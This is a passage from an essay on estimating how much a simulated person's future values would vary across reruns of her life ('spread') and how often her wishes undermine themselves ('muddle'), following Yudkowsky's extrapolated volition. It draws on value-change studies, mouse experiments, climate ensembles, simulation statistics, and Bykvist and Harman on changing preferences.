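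Measurement error exaggerates these figures. Even if nobody's values changed, a question with a reliability of 0.66 would give a correlation of about 0.66, and we would seem to see 75% as much variation. Long studies also cover mostly ordinary years, whereas Ana wants to know about the years when something drastic happens. Milton Rokeach, who devised the questionnaire that the Polish patients filled in, thought that values were relatively stable but could change rapidly after significant emotional events.

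### Why differences between people are not differences between runs

All these studies compare different people, whose personalities, families and finances already differed before they became parents, fell ill or emigrated. Greszta, Świderska and colleagues (2022), in *Gender differences in patient-perceived changes to the system of values*, found that men and women report significantly different changes after a cancer diagnosis. If two patients changed differently because of their gender, rerunning one patient's life wouldn't reproduce the difference.

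Suppose we could rerun each patient's life a thousand times from the day before the diagnosis. Each patient would have an average change over her thousand runs, and her individual runs would vary around it. As long as accidents strike patients independently, the variation that researchers see between people is the sum of two parts:

variance between people = variance in people's average changes + average variance between one person's runs

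Only the second part is spread between one person's runs, and the studies measure only the total. For freedom, the standard deviation between patients was about six places, a variance of 36. If half of that variance came from differences between the patients themselves, the variance between runs would be 18, and a typical patient's runs would have a standard deviation of about four places. If all of it came from those differences, her runs would all agree. The typical spread in how a patient's runs rank freedom could therefore be anywhere from zero to about six places. Ana's spread could be larger still, because that limit applies to the average patient and some people's lives are more sensitive to accidents.

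The ceiling also leaves out chance events that affect everyone in a study at once. All the patients in one country live through the same elections, recessions and changes in fashion. If history had gone differently, all of them might have come to value something else, and comparing them with one another would not show this.

### Identical twins and identical mice

Identical twins raised together come closer to two runs of one person, because they share genes and a childhood home. If one ends up devout and the other doesn't, those shared factors can't fully explain the difference. But twins influence each other, by imitating each other or by seeking different roles, which separate runs of Ana couldn't do. Twins also begin to diverge before birth, whereas Ana's runs would separate at 30, when her character is already settled. The differences between adult twins may therefore be larger than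 the differences between her runs at the same age.

*Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment* adds that human twins are difficult to follow for long periods, and that researchers can't manipulate their lives to find out why they diverge. With mice, researchers can control both genes and surroundings.

Freund, Brandmaier and colleagues, in *Emergence of individuality in genetically identical mice* (2013), put 40 inbred mice into one large enclosure and tracked their movements. The mice lived there for three months, according to Cossins in *The Neurobiology of Individuality*. As they got older, some came to roam the enclosure much more widely than others. The mice that roamed more also grew more new neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?* reports that differences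 in roaming accounted for 20% of the variation in this growth, but leaves open how far the new neurons cause the mice to become different.

A later experiment, *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* (2023), tracked 38 female mice for twelve weeks and again found that they grew more different from one another. Some kept roaming widely, while others came to roam less. The researchers put 15 mice in each group and left out eight, mostly because these had started to roam more. Leaving them out makes the mice look more sharply divided than they were.

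Feedback probably explains this. A mouse that happens to explore a little further has new experiences, these change its brain, and the changed brain makes it explore further still. *Competitive social feedback amplifies the role of early life contingency* (Zipple, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether competition strengthens such feedback. Genetically identical mice were released outdoors, where only the males fought over territory. In its report on the study, the radio station WHCP (2025) gave the example of a male who happens to win a fight with his twin over food and grows bigger as a result, which helps him win the next fight. The males soon divided into those with access to resources and those the others shut out, while the females stayed much more alike.

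The size of the effect depends on what the animals are doing and what the researchers measure. Females diverged in how much they roamed in the indoor enclosure, but not in how well they got resources outdoors. If something similar holds for people, we might expect more spread in the parts of Ana's life where one success leads to the next. An early promotion could make the next one more likely, and she might come to care about status because she has some. This is speculation, since nobody has tested it on human values.

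The mice may not have started out as similar as their genes suggest. *Natural variations in maternal behavior shape anxiety and hippocampal neurogenesis in offspring* (2026) found that even among inbred mice, differences in maternal care were associated with differences in the pups' behaviour. *Natural variations of adolescent neurogenesis and anxiety predict the hierarchical status* (2025) found that differences between adolescent inbred mice predicted which of them would later be dominant. So some of what looks like luck in an adult mouse results from earlier differences. The mice also share an enclosure, so one may keep to a corner because another has taken the middle.

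The main limitation of the mouse experiments is that they measured roaming, which isn't a value. They make it plausible that small accidents can push two nearly identical animals onto different and lasting paths, but they aren't evidence about whether two versions of Ana would disagree about what to do with an inheritance.

### Restarting a society

We would need to start a whole society several times from the same state to see the accidents that affect everyone at once. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) did this on a small scale in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, with two online experiments on 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans. In the first, they randomly divided 2,271 people among ten "worlds" and asked them about 20 unfamiliar political and cultural issues, such as whether to ban cryptocurrencies. People in eight of the worlds could see which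 party's earlier participants were more likely to agree with a statement, while people in the other two answered without this information.

The gap between the parties was nearly three times as large where people could see what others in their party thought. But on 13 of the 20 issues, which party was more likely to agree differed between worlds. Macy and colleagues compared the eight influence worlds in pairs and found that the parties had swapped sides on an issue 49% of the time, about as often as chance would produce.

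The first few people to answer accounted for much of the difference. The positions of the first ten correlated at 0.67 with those of everyone who came after, while the positions the parties took in the worlds without influence correlated at 0.18. A Republican in one world might have held her view because of which ten people logged on first, while being quite sure that it followed from Republican principles.

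In the second experiment, people could win money by predicting which party would agree with each statement, and they had to think about the reasons before giving their own opinion. Here the first ten were a weaker guide (0.42), and the worlds without influence were a better one (0.69). People's opinions seem to depend less on accident when they consider a question on its merits. This is mildly encouraging for Ana, who has time to think about her inheritance.

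Macy and colleagues chose issues on which people had few settled opinions, and they accept that strong religious and ideological commitments shape people's views on matters such as abortion. Their worlds also contained different people, though random assignment had made the groups similar. We therefore learn more from the experiment about the society around Ana than about Ana herself. If she emigrates and makes new friends, her views on questions she has never considered may depend on who happens to speak first, but her love for her sister probably won't.

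It is unclear whether such differences last. An earlier experiment, Music Lab, let separate groups download unfamiliar songs, and some songs became hits in one group and flops in another. Arnout van de Rijt later reanalysed the data and found the groups drifting towards the choices people made without influence. Macy and colleagues found no such drift in their own worlds, but they had shown people only which party was more favourable, not by how much, so that an early lead would be hard to reverse. They couldn't rule out that the worlds would eventually have converged.

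### Predicting lives from thousands of facts

If facts about a person settled how her life would go, someone who knew enough of them should be able to predict it. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) tested this in the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. They gave researchers data on 4,242 American families, with 12,942 variables for each, collected between a child's birth and the age of nine. They also gave them six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families and asked them to predict these for the rest. The outcomes included the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted, and whether the child's main carer had been laid off.

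All 160 teams predicted poorly. The organizers scored them on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 is perfect prediction. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well as the best entries.

The unexplained 80% of the variation in grades may not all be luck, because predictions can fail for other reasons. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions failed. They divide the error into two parts. *Learning error* arises because the teams had too few cases to work out how all those variables relate to the outcome. *Irreducible error* remains because children with identical data still get different grades,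 so no method could predict them all from those data.

Some irreducible error comes from things the survey didn't record. A girl called Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities. Another girl, Hennessey, said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, which left out the physical fights and calls to the police. An accurate simulator would include both facts, so neither would add to the spread.

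Other errors came from events after the survey ended. Bella had a happy childhood, but her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. The best model had predicted a grade average of 3.15 for Charles, but he got 1.75 because he spent one term attending his online school from the basement and playing video games. His mother stopped this and his grades recovered.

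Whether events like these count as spread depends on when the runs begin. If Bella's father already had an undetected heart defect when she was nine, his death might happen in nearly every run from that age, whereas a fatal car crash would happen in few of them. Charles's bad term shows that two runs can differ when they stop, even though they would agree again if they continued for another year.

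The best model removed about a fifth of the error in predicting grades, so the average variance between runs of one child could be at most about four-fifths of the variance between children, and it could be far less. Better information can lower this ceiling. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) used essays by people born in Britain in 1958, and its predictions were nearly as accurate as those from genetic data or expert assessment, or more accurate. Its outcomes were different from most of those in the Challenge, so the two results don't conflict, but they suggest that some of what looks like luck in one dataset may come from causes that weren't recorded.

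None of the six outcomes in the Challenge measured a person's values. A woman can lose her job in one run and keep it in another, yet want the same things for her family in both. She can also have the same job and house in two runs, but in one of them no longer believe in anything she used to care about.

### What Ana can assume

Ana has good reason to expect her values to differ somewhat between runs. People differ widely in how they say illness changed them, nearly identical animals can come to behave quite differently, and groups of similar people can settle on opposite opinions about new questions. She also has reason to doubt that everything about her could change, because most people's values are fairly stable and the most striking reversals concern matters on which people had no firm opinion beforehand.

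Any figure for how much her values would differ between runs would be a guess. It would also be a guess to say that motherhood would make them differ more than emigration would, or that her runs would keep drifting apart as she aged. The male mice grew more different over time, while the Music Lab groups grew more alike, and either could be the better model for a woman between 40 and 75.

Researchers could learn more from events that happen to people at random. The sex of a first child is nearly random, so mothers of girls and mothers of boys should be much the same on average before the birth. If their values differed ten years later, the difference would come from the child's sex and what followed from it. But this comparison would measure only the average effect. If having a daughter made some women more cautious and others bolder, the effects could cancel out and leave the two groups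 with the same average, even though nearly every mother would have had different values if her child had been of the other sex.

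## How many lives to run and how to measure their spread

With a simulator, we could give Ana a daughter in one run and a son in another, which no study of real mothers can do. We would still learn very little from comparing two runs, because they might have ended differently even if both children had been girls. So we need to know how many lives to run and how to describe the differences between them.

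### What spread means

Yudkowsky uses "spread" for cases where a person's extrapolated volition is "unpredictable, intractable, or random". In his example, you might predictably want a banana tomorrow, predictably not want one, or predictably have a 30% chance of wanting one, and only the 30% case has spread. He says the 30% could depend on quantum events that could go either way, settled facts that nobody knows, or calculations too hard to carry out.

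In this case, extrapolation should report the 30% as its range of possibilities. A process that reported only "no banana", because that is likelier, would discard part of what it found.

For a wish like this one, a simple measure of spread is the chance that two runs disagree. The chance that the person wants the banana in one run but not the other is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%. With two outcomes, this measure ranges from zero when all runs agree to 50% when they split evenly. It also works for Ana's three options. Suppose she wants to keep the inheritance for children in 50% of her runs, give it away in 30%, and spend it on a new life in 20%. Two runs agree with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 38%, so they disagree 62% of the time.

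We could instead score how much each older Ana cares about security, from 0 to 100, and calculate the standard deviation of the scores. The spread in values can be large even when the spread in answers is small. For example, a devout Ana and an Ana who cares mostly about her friends may both want the money to go to the same hospice.

Extrapolating a person's wish to be better can make the spread larger or smaller. In Yudkowsky's example, someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person. But a single uncertainty about what kind of person they want to be could affect millions of later decisions.

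### Chance, ignorance and simulator error

So far, we have assumed that the simulator is accurate and starts from the real Ana. In practice, nobody would know everything about her, and the simulator would make mistakes. Runs could then differ because of chance in her life, our ignorance about who she is at 30, or errors in the simulator. These roughly match Yudkowsky's three sources, since a simulator that can't finish a calculation has to approximate it.

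Better data about Ana reduces our ignorance, and a better simulator makes fewer errors, but her runs would still differ by chance even if both were perfect.

Climate scientists have had to make the same distinctions. In *Uncertainty in climate change projections* (2010), Deser, Phillips and colleagues ran one climate model 40 times from 2000 to 2060 with the same greenhouse gas emissions. Every run started with the same ocean, land and sea ice conditions, and only the atmosphere differed, yet the runs drifted apart. Deser and colleagues estimate that this kind of variability accounts for at least half of the disagreement between different climate models about trends up to 2060. Most of those models had contributed fewer than three runs each, so it was easy to mistake chance variation for a difference between models.

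*Strength in Numbers*, by Deser, Lehner and colleagues, describes sets of climate model runs that begin with temperature differences of about 10⁻¹⁴ degrees. The results for a single city can vary widely, though the city will experience only one outcome. In some runs of one model, Dallas breaks its historical July heat records almost continuously from the late 2060s, while in others whole decades pass without a record, even as late as the 2090s.

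If Ana loves her sister at 30, that will probably still affect what she wants at 60, so learning more about her now could narrow the range of results decades later. By contrast, the climate's starting state has almost no effect over land after a few years, so measuring today's atmosphere more precisely won't help predict the weather of 2060.

Simulator errors are harder to notice because they don't always make runs differ. If the simulator wrongly makes everyone more religious with age, all the older Anas will be too devout, and they may agree closely. We could detect this by comparing simulators built by different people in different ways, but only if they didn't all make the same mistake.

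A simulator can also get the amount of chance wrong. Deser and colleagues describe a check that uses the historical record to estimate how much temperature trends could have varied. In parts of western North America, one model overstated the variability of 50-year trends by up to 50%. Nobody could make the same check for Ana, because she has only 30 years of history and will live the next 30 only once. The studies of patients and parents give only a rough upper limit for an average person.

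### Separating chance from ignorance

A 30% chance of wanting a banana could describe two different people. One person's wish depends on chance events tomorrow, so she would want a banana in 30% of her runs. The other person's wish is already settled by her body chemistry, but we don't know it and are 30% confident that she will want one. If every run starts from a new guess about the person, both people will want a banana in about 30% of their runs.

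To tell the cases apart, we can make several starting models, each a complete description of a person who fits what we know, and run each one many times. If the wish depends on chance, every model will want a banana in about 30% of its runs. If it depends on body chemistry, some models will want one every time and the rest never will. The variance splits in two here just as it did for the cancer patients, by a rule called the law of total variance:

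total variance = average variance within each starting model + variance between the models' averages

If we count wanting a banana as 1 and not wanting one as 0, the total variance is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. All of this variance lies within the models if the wish depends on chance, and between them if it depends on unknown body chemistry.

The spread in Ana's answers will usually come partly from how her life unfolds and partly from what we don't know about her now. Suppose we build 100 versions of her that fit her interviews and diaries, run each version 50 times, and ask every older Ana what percentage of the inheritance the 30-year-old should keep for children. Say the average variance within a version is 300 and the variance between the versions' averages is 100, for a total of 400 and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If we learned everything about the present Ana, we would expect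 the variance to fall only to about 300, a standard deviation of 17, so more interviews would barely help. If the two variances were swapped, learning everything about her would reduce the standard deviation to about 10, and more interviews would probably be worthwhile.

Too few runs per version would make us overestimate our ignorance. With three runs each, luck would add 300 ÷ 3, or 100, to the variance of the averages, making it 200, twice the true amount. Analysis of variance, a standard statistical method, corrects for this by subtracting the part due to luck. In *Monte Carlo Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Level Simulation Models*, O'Hagan, Stevenson and Madan (2007) applied the method to simulations of individual patients and reported that it typically cuts the computing needed by a factor of at least 20.

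Medical researchers already use this kind of nesting. *Home Telemonitoring and a Diagnostic Algorithm in the Management of Heart Failure* drew 500 sets of values for its model's uncertain quantities and simulated 100 patients with each set. Those 100 patients were different people, but each version of Ana has to restart as the same person every time, because otherwise differences between people would be mixed with the effects of chance.

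If we only want the average result, it is most efficient to use a new version of Ana for every run. To separate the spread caused by chance from the spread caused by our ignorance about Ana, we need at least two runs of each version. We could divide 5,000 runs among 2,500 versions with two runs each, which covers more of the people Ana might be, or among 100 versions with 50 runs each, which shows more clearly how any one of them could turn out.

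We can vary the simulator's rules in the same way, along with the starting person. *A Practical ANOVA Approach for Uncertainty Analysis in Population-Based Disease Microsimulation Models* did this for a simulation of disease and found that uncertainty about the equations contributed more to the variance of the total cost than uncertainty about the starting conditions. Something similar could easily be true for Ana, because we might know a great deal about her at 30 and very little about how illness changes people.

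### Removing one experience and keeping the luck

If Ana leaves emigration out of a new set of runs that also has new chance events, some of the difference between the sets will come from who fell ill or who met whom. She can avoid this by repeating each run with the same chance events and changing only the emigration. Any difference between the original run and its repeat then comes from emigrating and its consequences.

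Simulation researchers call this method *common random numbers*. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, apply it to models of disease in which simulated people meet, infect each other and have children. It works because of how variances combine:

variance of the difference = variance with emigration + variance without − 2 × covariance

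The covariance is positive if runs that come out high with emigration also tend to come out high without it. Suppose the standard deviation is 20 points in each set. If the sets are independent, the variance of the difference is 400 + 400, or 800. If matching the chance events produces a correlation of 0.8, the covariance is 320 and the variance of the difference falls to 800 − 2 × 320, or 160. We would then need only a fifth as many runs for the same precision. Klein and colleagues found savings of more than tenfold in some of their applications.

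The saving matters most when the effect is small. For unmatched runs, Deser and colleagues' 2010 paper uses a rule for the smallest number that can detect a change:

number of runs = 8 ÷ (size of the change ÷ standard deviation)²

If emigration lowers the share Ana wants to keep for children by 5 points on average, we need at least 128 runs with emigration and 128 without to detect this. If the two runs in each pair have the same luck, we need at least 26 pairs. With these numbers, a real effect of 5 points would still miss statistical significance about half the time.

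Two runs can have different luck even when they start from the same *seed*, the number that determines the whole list of random numbers a computer uses to decide chance events. Suppose the tenth number decides whether Ana catches flu and the eleventh decides whether she meets her future husband. If emigrating adds a chance event before these, perhaps which flat she finds, the tenth number now decides the flat, the eleventh decides the flu, and every later event also gets a different number. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, give the example of a vaccine that does nothing. The simulation uses a random number to check whether the vaccine worked for each person who gets it, so even a useless vaccine can change the course of a simulated epidemic. Their solution is to attach each random number to a particular event, such as one person's chance of infecting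 another on a certain day, so that the event gets the same number whatever happened earlier in the run.

The same random number can still lead to different outcomes in the two runs. Suppose Ana falls ill at 34 if her number is below 0.05 at home or below 0.04 abroad. With a number of 0.03 she falls ill in both runs, but with 0.045 she falls ill only at home, and we rightly count that as an effect of emigration. Other events have no counterpart in the other run. Buffalo and colleagues mention children whose parent survives only because of a vaccine. If Ana emigrates, she may marry someone she would never have met at home, and much of her life after that will have no counterpart in the run where she stays. The two runs in a pair will probably become less alike the longer they continue, so pairing them will reduce the number of runs needed by less.

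Matched runs could also reveal effects that cancel out in an average, such as when having a daughter makes Ana bolder in some pairs and more cautious in others. But what we see in individual pairs depends partly on how the programmer matched the luck. Suppose Ana has a 50% chance of becoming religious whether or not she emigrates, and both runs in a pair use the same random number between 0 and 1. One programmer makes her religious whenever the number is below 0.5, so emigration never changes her religion. Another makes her religious below 0.5 at home and above 0.5 abroad, so emigration changes her religion in every pair. Both simulators give the right probabilities and the same average effect of zero. We can rely on the average, but we shouldn't conclude much from the pairs unless we have an independent reason to prefer one way of matching the luck.

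### How many runs are enough

Suppose that in 5% of the lives Ana could have, she ends up wanting to give everything away. If we run her life n times, with independent luck each time, the chance that we never see this branch is

(1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the branch's probability. After 20 runs, the chance of having missed a 5% branch is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. We need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A branch with a probability of 20% takes 14 runs, and one with a probability of 1% takes 299.

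There may be several such branches. If Ana has ten, each with a 5% probability, then after 59 runs there is still about a 40% chance that we have missed at least one. It takes a little over 100 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing all ten. A matched pair counts as only one run here, because a hundred pairs that share their luck explore fewer possibilities than two hundred independent runs.

Seeing a branch once doesn't tell us how common it is. To estimate a probability of 5% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, we need about 1,800 runs. Measuring the spread also takes more runs than measuring the average, as Milinski, Maher and Olonscheck (2020), in *How large does a large ensemble need to be?*, show for climate models. They found that detecting a change in the spread takes the most runs. If Ana wants to know whether motherhood makes her future values less predictable, and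 not just different, she will probably need many runs.

Milinski and colleagues conclude that the right number of runs depends on the question and on how large an error we can accept. To find that number for Ana with the method they suggest, we would run her life 200 times, draw many random groups of 10, 20 or 50 from those runs, and see how far each group's result is from the result for all 200. We would then choose the smallest group size with an acceptable error. If that size is more than half of the runs we have, we shouldn't trust it. Groups of 190 out of 200, for example, will always agree closely because they contain nearly the same runs.

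Adding more runs doesn't make Ana herself more predictable. A million runs could establish very precisely that she has a 30% chance of wanting to give the money away, but we still wouldn't know whether she would want to.

### What an average hides

Very different sets of runs can have the same average and standard deviation. This can happen with the percentage of the inheritance that each older Ana wants the 30-year-old to keep for children.

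Three sets of runs can have the same average, 50%, and the same standard deviation, 20 points, but contain different patterns of answers. In the first, the answers form a bell curve around 50%, which describes one kind of Ana with a fairly flexible view. In the second, half of the Anas say 30% and half say 70%. In the third, 80% of them say 60% and the rest say 10%. The second and third sets each contain two kinds of Ana, none of whom wants to keep 50%.

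We should therefore look at all the answers before summarizing them. If they form clusters, we can report how many runs are in each and what those runs have in common. Perhaps most of the Anas who say 10% had a child who needed expensive treatment and recovered in a charity hospital. That would tell us much more than a standard deviation, because her wishes might be predictable once we know which of these lives she will have.

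It also helps to look at several values together. Suppose half of the Anas care a great deal about family and half very little, and the same is true of independence. There might be two kinds of Ana, one devoted to her family and one to her independence. Or there might be four, including one who cares about both and one who cares about neither. We can't tell which from the figures for each value on its own.

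Apparent clusters can also arise by chance. Twenty answers drawn from a single bell curve will often seem to form two groups, especially if we are looking for them. A simple check is to define the clusters using half of the runs and see whether the other half fall into the same ones.

### Whether a population is more predictable than a person

Yudkowsky thought that spread might be less of a problem for humanity as a whole. He imagines an approximate extrapolation that lets us be 99% confident that, in a perfect one, between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposition.

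Suppose each of N people has a probability p of agreeing, and the correlation between any two people's answers is r. The variance of the share who agree is

p(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r] ÷ N

If people's answers are independent of one another, r is zero and the variance is p(1 − p) ÷ N. There were about six billion people when Yudkowsky wrote, so with p at 80%, the share who agree would almost certainly be within about a thousandth of a percentage point of 80%. The insurer is in the same situation when houses catch fire independently.

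But a drought makes every house in a region more likely to burn in the same summer. When N is very large, the formula reduces to p(1 − p)r, and adding more people no longer helps. For a 99% interval to stay within two points of 80%, the standard deviation must be below about 0.78 points, so r must be below about 0.0004. With r that small, learning that one person agrees raises the probability that another does from 80% to at most 80.008%. If r were 0.01, which most social scientists would regard as negligible, the interval would run from about 70% to 90%, and billions of people would be no more predictable than 100 independent ones.

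Shared history could easily produce a correlation of 0.01. A war, a new religion or a popular film can shift the values of millions of people in the same direction. In Macy and colleagues' online worlds, a few early answers were enough to change which party supported an issue. Errors in the extrapolation can have the same effect. If the simulator makes everyone slightly too generous, its mistakes about different people won't cancel out.

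Climate models support Yudkowsky up to a point. Milinski and colleagues found that about 50 runs were enough to estimate the effect of outside influences, such as greenhouse gases and volcanic eruptions, on the global average temperature to within 0.02 degrees. But over most land regions, they needed more than 50 runs to get within 0.1 degrees. Many local accidents cancel out in the global average, and the same may be true of people's private misfortunes.

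His suggestion is also more plausible for wishes that almost everyone shares. Yudkowsky guessed that extrapolated volitions are more likely to converge when the need is more obvious. If each person has a 99% chance of agreeing, p(1 − p) falls from 0.16 to about 0.01, and r only has to be below about 0.006 for the same precision. This calculation is rough so close to 100%. But we might be able to predict that humanity would want to prevent a deadly plague, even if we couldn't predict whether 60% or 90% of people would want to live to 200.

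## Telling muddle from spread

More runs would show how predictable Ana's wishes are, but a wish can be perfectly predictable and still impossible to satisfy. Yudkowsky imagines a person who wouldn't want a banana if they got one tomorrow, but would complain indignantly that they wanted one if they didn't. Anyone who knew this person well could predict both reactions, so there is no spread, but nobody could please them. Yudkowsky calls this *muddle*, a word he also uses for inconsistent wishes in general.

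Fred can also be muddled about his boxes. Suppose he asks for box A, refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, and won't discuss what his friend should do if he is wrong. He will still be indignant and bewildered if his friend gives him box A and he finds it empty. The Fred we met earlier would have asked for box B as soon as he learned the truth, but this one won't let his friend correct him.

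### Muddle, spread and distance

We find spread by comparing runs with each other, and muddle by comparing what Ana wants when she gets something with what she wants when she doesn't. We find distance by comparing an older Ana's wish with what the 30-year-old Ana could come to understand.

Yudkowsky measures distance from "ground zero", your actual decision, and grades it in three steps. At a short distance, you would readily agree with the extrapolated wish once someone explained it. At a medium distance, you would need a long education and a lot of argument before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, you would find it incomprehensible.

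Suppose every older Ana wants to leave the inheritance to a hospice, so there is no spread. If the 30-year-old would agree once she heard what the hospice does, the distance is short. If she would agree only after years of nursing dying people, the distance is medium. If she could never follow the older Anas' reasons, however patiently they explained them, the distance is long.

Whether a distance counts as short or medium can depend on what people are used to. Yudkowsky rates Fred's later horror at having wanted to kill Steve as medium distance, but suspects that people who routinely modified their own minds would call it short.

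These grades leave out a common case. Ana may fully understand the egoist she would become after reading the novel and still not want to become her. The distance is neither short nor medium, because no explanation would persuade her, and it isn't long, because Yudkowsky reserves that for wishes that are incomprehensible, not merely outrageous. When one person is helping another, his rule is that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Fred's decision stands. He thinks a powerful AI needs different precautions.

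### Two lives and four ratings

Suppose we run Ana's life with and without children, and ask each older Ana to rate both lives from 0 to 10. The four ratings can form several patterns, including these:

| Pattern | Mother rates parenthood | Mother rates life without children | Non-mother rates parenthood | Non-mother rates life without children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both prefer parenthood | 8 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
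| Each prefers her own life | 8 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Each prefers the other life | 4 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

If both prefer parenthood, Ana will be satisfied if she has children and regret it if she doesn't. Fred's original choice had this pattern, so looking for regret singled out box B.

If each version of Ana prefers her own life, Ana will be satisfied whatever she does. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) describes a philosopher who can take a job in Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will come to prefer whichever life he chooses.

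If each prefers the other life, Ana will be dissatisfied whatever she does. Bykvist's example is a person considering marriage. If they marry, they will develop such high standards for marriage that they would rather be single. If they stay single, their standards will be lower and they will wish they had married. This is the only one of the three patterns that is muddle in Yudkowsky's sense.

We can't tell the last two patterns apart by counting recommendations. Suppose Ana has children in half of her runs. Half of the Anas will recommend parenthood whether each prefers her own life or the other one. In the first case the mothers recommend it, and in the second the Anas without children do.

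None of the patterns so far contains spread, because we know what Ana will want once we know which life she leads. But if 40% of the runs with children end with her wishing she hadn't had any, two of these runs picked at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 48%, whatever she would want without children.

If Ana would be content without children, having them is a gamble she can avoid. If she would always wish she had had them, she is certain to regret not having children and has a 40% chance of regretting having them, so her wish is partly muddled. It would not be muddled at all if no mothers regretted their choice, and completely muddled if all of them did.

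The Anas without children may disagree with one another too. Suppose 40% of mothers regret having children and 70% of the others regret not having them. If we pair each run that includes children with one that doesn't, the share of pairs in which both Anas want the other's life is

at least a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b

where a and b are the two rates of regret. Here it is between 10% and 40%, and it would be 28% if the two kinds of regret were independent. As with emigration, the result depends on how the programmer matches the luck in each pair, so it is better to report both rates than a single figure for muddle.

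### Being glad afterwards

People often decide to do something because they expect to be glad they did it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, argues that this reasoning is usually sound. In her example, staying in to write a paper is a better choice than going to a film, which explains both why she should stay in and why she will be glad tomorrow that she did.

Harman then considers a 14-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. If she has one, she will love him and be glad she had him, even if she realizes her life would have gone much better if she had waited. Harman thinks this gladness is entirely reasonable. But it comes from love for a particular child, and she doesn't love him yet, so it gives her no reason to conceive now. If she waits until her twenties, she will have a different child and be glad she had that one instead.

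Harman also argues that being glad either way would not make both choices reasonable, because the girl can already see that waiting would be much better.

She says later gladness is a poor guide when it is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence, comes from love for someone, or comes from being unable to identify with the person you would otherwise have been. The last two are normal after a transformative experience. In a run where Ana becomes a mother, she may be glad because parenthood suits her, or only because she loves her daughter.

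We can put rough numbers on how weak this evidence is. Suppose Ana would be glad in 95% of her runs as a mother if parenthood suited her, and in 85% if it didn't. If we start at 50%, one glad mother raises the probability that parenthood suits Ana to only about 53%. One mother who regrets parenthood lowers it to 25%, because regret is three times as likely if parenthood doesn't suit her. These figures are invented, but if love makes nearly all mothers glad, we learn more from a mother's regret than from her gladness.

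How strongly someone feels doesn't settle the matter either. In a footnote, Harman describes Mary, who has four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth would make the whole family considerably worse off. Yet if Mary had the child, she would be glad of her choice far more intensely than if she had stopped at four, because prudence doesn't inspire the same passion as love.

Harman thinks some outcomes are better in the ways a person should care about, whatever that person prefers afterwards, so she can say that Mary and the 14-year-old would be choosing badly. An idealizing subjectivist has to take the standard for judging a choice from somebody's attitudes, and those attitudes change with the choice.

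### How each person rates the life she leads

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, proposes such a standard. He argues that when your choices will shape your preferences, what is prudent depends on how you feel about a life while you are leading it, not on how you would have felt about a life you never led.

In the table, we would therefore compare the mother's rating of parenthood with the other Ana's rating of life without children. Parenthood wins 8 to 4 when both prefer it, and 8 to 7 when each prefers her own life. When each prefers the other life, the two lives tie at 4. If the mother in this last case rated her own life 5 instead of 4, parenthood would win even though she would regret it.

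This standard seems right for Mary. With five children, she might rate her own life 6 and a life without the youngest 1. With four, she might rate her own life 8 and a life with a fifth child 7. She would be much gladder of her choice with five children, since she would prefer her own life by five points rather than one, but her life would be going less well. If love led her to rate the harder life with five children 9 instead, Bykvist's standard would favour it.

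The standard can also overrule a preference that both Anas share. Suppose the mother rates parenthood 5 and life without children 3, while the other Ana rates them 10 and 8. Both prefer parenthood, but the mother is lukewarm about her life and the other Ana is very happy with hers. On Bykvist's view, life without children is better for Ana. He finds it implausible that a life could be better for someone just because she would prefer it whichever life she led, when she would feel neutral about living it and would enjoy the alternative.

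All this requires comparing ratings from different Anas, and a mother's 8 may not mean the same as a non-mother's 8. Bykvist replies that we compare people's attitudes all the time, as when we say that one person loves her partner more than another loves his.

A bigger limitation for our purposes is that Bykvist asks which life is better for the person who leads it. If older Anas disagree about giving the money to charity, they may be disagreeing about what other people need, and we can't settle that by asking which Ana is happier.

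### Choices that undermine themselves

Decision theorists call a similar problem *Death in Damascus*. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death has already decided where to wait, based on a very reliable prediction of what the man will do. Whichever city the man chooses, his choice is good evidence that Death will be there, so he wants to switch to the other.

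An option is *ratifiable* if it still looks at least as good as the alternatives once you suppose you have chosen it. Neither city is ratifiable, and Bykvist notes that the marriage dilemma has no ratifiable option either. Harman mentions a rule against doing anything you will regret, in connection with the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. That rule would forbid both cities, and it would forbid both lives when each Ana prefers the other's life.

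The reasons are different, though. The man always wants to live, and his choice is evidence about where Death is. Ana's choice changes what she wants. Her 30-year-old self needn't waver unless she defers to her future selves. If she does, leaning towards or away from motherhood gives her a reason to choose the opposite.

Tossing a coin would also help the man but not Ana. If Death can't predict the coin, the man has an even chance of surviving. Ana would want the other life whichever way the coin fell.

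But her situation may be much less serious than his. Suppose each Ana rates her own life 8 and the other life 9. This is still muddle, because she will prefer the other life whichever one she leads, but she will have a good life either way.

### What parents and people without children say

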